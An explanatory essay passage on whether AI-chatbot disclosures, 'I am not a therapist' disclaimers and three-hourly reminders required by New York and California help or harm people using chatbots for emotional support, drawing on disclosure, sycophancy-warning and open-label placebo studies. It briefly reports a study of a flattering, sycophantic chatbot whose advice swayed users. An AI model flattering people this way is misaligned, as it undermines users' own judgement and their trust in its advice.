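In ordinary chatbot conversations, a label saying that the chatbot is an AI rarely corrects a mistake. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Afterwards, 98 per cent of those who had seen no label said they had talked to an AI chatbot, compared with 99 per cent of those who had seen one. Almost 30 per cent of the people without a label mistakenly remembered seeing one. A label would probably matter more on a site where a character claims to be a licensed doctor.

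*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three notices on a flattering chatbot. A plain AI disclosure made no significant difference to how people saw the chatbot. A warning that it was sycophantic lowered people's trust in its morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their intention to return by 0.15. A warning that also mentioned the impact of flattery had similar effects. These effects were small, and the warnings did little to reduce how much the chatbot's advice swayed people.

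*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had more success with a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade. The notice reduced persuasion, although about a fifth of the people who saw it didn't remember it afterwards. In both experiments, people responded more to being told what the chatbot was doing to them than to being told what it was.

Neither experiment was about comfort. No published study seems to have tested the notices that New York and California require, in the wording the laws use, on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support.

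### Reminding someone every three hours

New York's reminder must tell users that the companion is software and also, according to Higley (2026) in *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*, that it "is unable to feel human emotion". The second statement concerns the caring part of empathy, which an AI label weakens most, so it might reduce comfort more than "I am an AI" does.

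The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper in February 2026 about reminding people that chatbots aren't human. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become attached despite knowing their companions aren't human. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likewise found that users attached emotional significance to conversations they knew were artificial.

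Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminders could do harm. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make them feel closer to it. A reminder that it isn't human could therefore strengthen their attachment. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone, because their only source of support is not a person. In the most extreme case, they warn, someone might want to die to join the chatbot, an idea that appeared in the final message of a young person who died by suicide. That message is a reason to word reminders carefully, but it doesn't show that a reminder has ever had this effect.

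Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument has a tension in it, because if users already know that the chatbot isn't human, it is hard to see how reminding them could hurt them or bring them closer to it. The best explanation is probably that people can know something without having it in mind. A widow knows that her husband is dead, but hearing it every three hours would still hurt her. If reminders work this way, they might also prompt a user to ring a friend, as legislators hope. Neither the researchers nor the legislators had an experiment that settles which effect is larger.

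Few users would see the repeated reminder. Even the heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues would not have reached the three-hour mark on a typical day. The reminder mostly reaches very heavy users, who probably include many of the isolated people it might upset. It is also triggered by time, regardless of what the conversation is about. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out when a chatbot should send a reminder, since one may do less harm in a casual conversation than in one about loneliness.

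### An untested sentence

There is even less evidence about the effect of saying "I am not a therapist." No published experiment appears to have compared users who saw this notice with users who didn't, to test whether it made them feel less comforted, confide less or become more likely to seek care.

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), a study of people who use general-purpose chatbots for their mental health, argues that disclaimers fail to curb this use. Many people do use chatbots this way despite the disclaimers, but that doesn't show that disclaimers have no effect. Without them, even more people might do it, or rely on the chatbots more heavily.

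A disclaimer could also backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers on medical and financial information, suggests that people may stop noticing a warning they see often, or may trust the system more because they take the warning as a sign of honesty. Similarly, a friend who begins with "I'm no doctor" can sound more believable for having admitted it.

A company could easily test the effect of such statements by randomly assigning new users to see "I am an AI", "I am not a therapist", both or neither, while keeping the links to crisis lines for everyone. A few weeks later, it could ask about belief, feeling and behaviour separately: who users think would find out if they were in danger, how well understood they feel, and whether they have talked to a friend or a doctor about the problem.

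### Placebos that patients know are placebos

The closest comparison is research on open-label placebos. In these trials, researchers tell patients that the pills contain no active ingredient and measure whether the patients improve anyway. This tests doctors' long-held assumption that a placebo works only if the patient thinks it might be a real drug.

In 2010, Kaptchuk, who led the sham acupuncture experiment, tested whether placebos help patients who know they are taking them. As in the earlier experiment, the patients had irritable bowel syndrome. *Placebos without Deception* reports that patients who took the placebos improved significantly more than patients who had the same contact with practitioners but no pills.

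Later trials had similar results. *Open-label placebos* (Spille, Fendel and colleagues, 2023) pooled 13 experiments on people who weren't patients and found an average benefit of 0.43 standard deviations in self-reported outcomes. *The roles of expectation, comparator, administration route, and population* (Buergler, Sezer and colleagues, 2023) found that open-label placebos could also help patients, based on 25 trials with 2,006 participants. The benefits are clearest in self-reports, but participants knew whether they had been given anything, so hope and disappointment may have affected their answers.

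If telling patients that a pill is a placebo doesn't cancel its effect, saying "I am not a therapist" might not cancel the effect of a comforting conversation. But the researchers in the 2010 trial told patients both that the pills contained no drug and that they could still help. They also explained what is known about placebo effects, encouraged patients to suspend disbelief, gave them a positive but realistic idea of what to expect, and asked them to take the pills faithfully.

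A typical disclaimer contains only the discouraging half of the placebo script. To match the whole script, a chatbot would have to say something like, "I'm an AI and not a therapist, but many people feel better after putting a worry into words, and it works best if you try what we discuss." This is arguably more honest than a bare disclaimer, as long as the evidence supports it. But a company's lawyers might well delete the second half, because the Illinois act covers services provided to "improve" mental health, and the sentence comes close to promising improvement.

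A bare disclaimer could therefore reduce the benefit that comes from expecting to get better, which is one of Wampold's three routes. This would probably matter less if the chatbot offered more than consolation. The woman who avoids the underground could learn from riding one stop that panic passes, whatever she thinks of the chatbot that suggested the ride.

The 2010 trial can't show whether honesty weakens warmth, because both groups had a warm relationship with a practitioner, and the practitioner was human.

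### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer can correct a false belief if it is specific enough. "I am not a therapist" leaves the user to work out what follows. For Sophie Rottenberg, the most important fact was that the chatbot she called Harry couldn't alert anyone. A notice could say that nobody is reading the conversation and that the chatbot can't call for help, if both are true. It could also say that the company doesn't owe users a therapist's confidentiality, which some people would want to know before they type anything. Users are less likely to know these facts than to know that the chatbot is an AI.

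A notice can also set expectations. If a chatbot tells the man at the start that it can help him think through a bad week but can't assess or treat depression, he has less reason to mistake ten nights of sympathy for treatment. But he may not remember the notice by the tenth night.

A chatbot can also point the user towards other help, and chatbots already do this far more often than they disclaim expertise. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) put mental health questions to 41 language models, writing as a patient, a caregiver or a clinician. Of 35,055 answers, 85 per cent recommended consulting a professional, while 11 per cent included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, not a doctor, or not qualified to give medical advice. When the question was written as a patient or caregiver, 95 per cent of answers recommended a professional. The disclaimer rate varied widely by model. It was below 2 per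 cent for 21 models and 91 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

A referral gives the person something to do, but these figures record only what the models wrote, and nobody checked whether any patient made an appointment. A recommendation that appears in 95 per cent of answers may also become as easy to ignore as any other standard notice. A referral would probably have more effect if it responded to something the man had just said, such as that he hasn't slept properly for two weeks, and named a clinic he could ring in the morning.

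No experiment has yet shown that either notice prevents attachment, takes away the comfort of a warm conversation, or gets people to see a therapist. A legislature that requires one can reasonably expect users to be better informed. To protect someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night, it will also have to regulate how the chatbot behaves.
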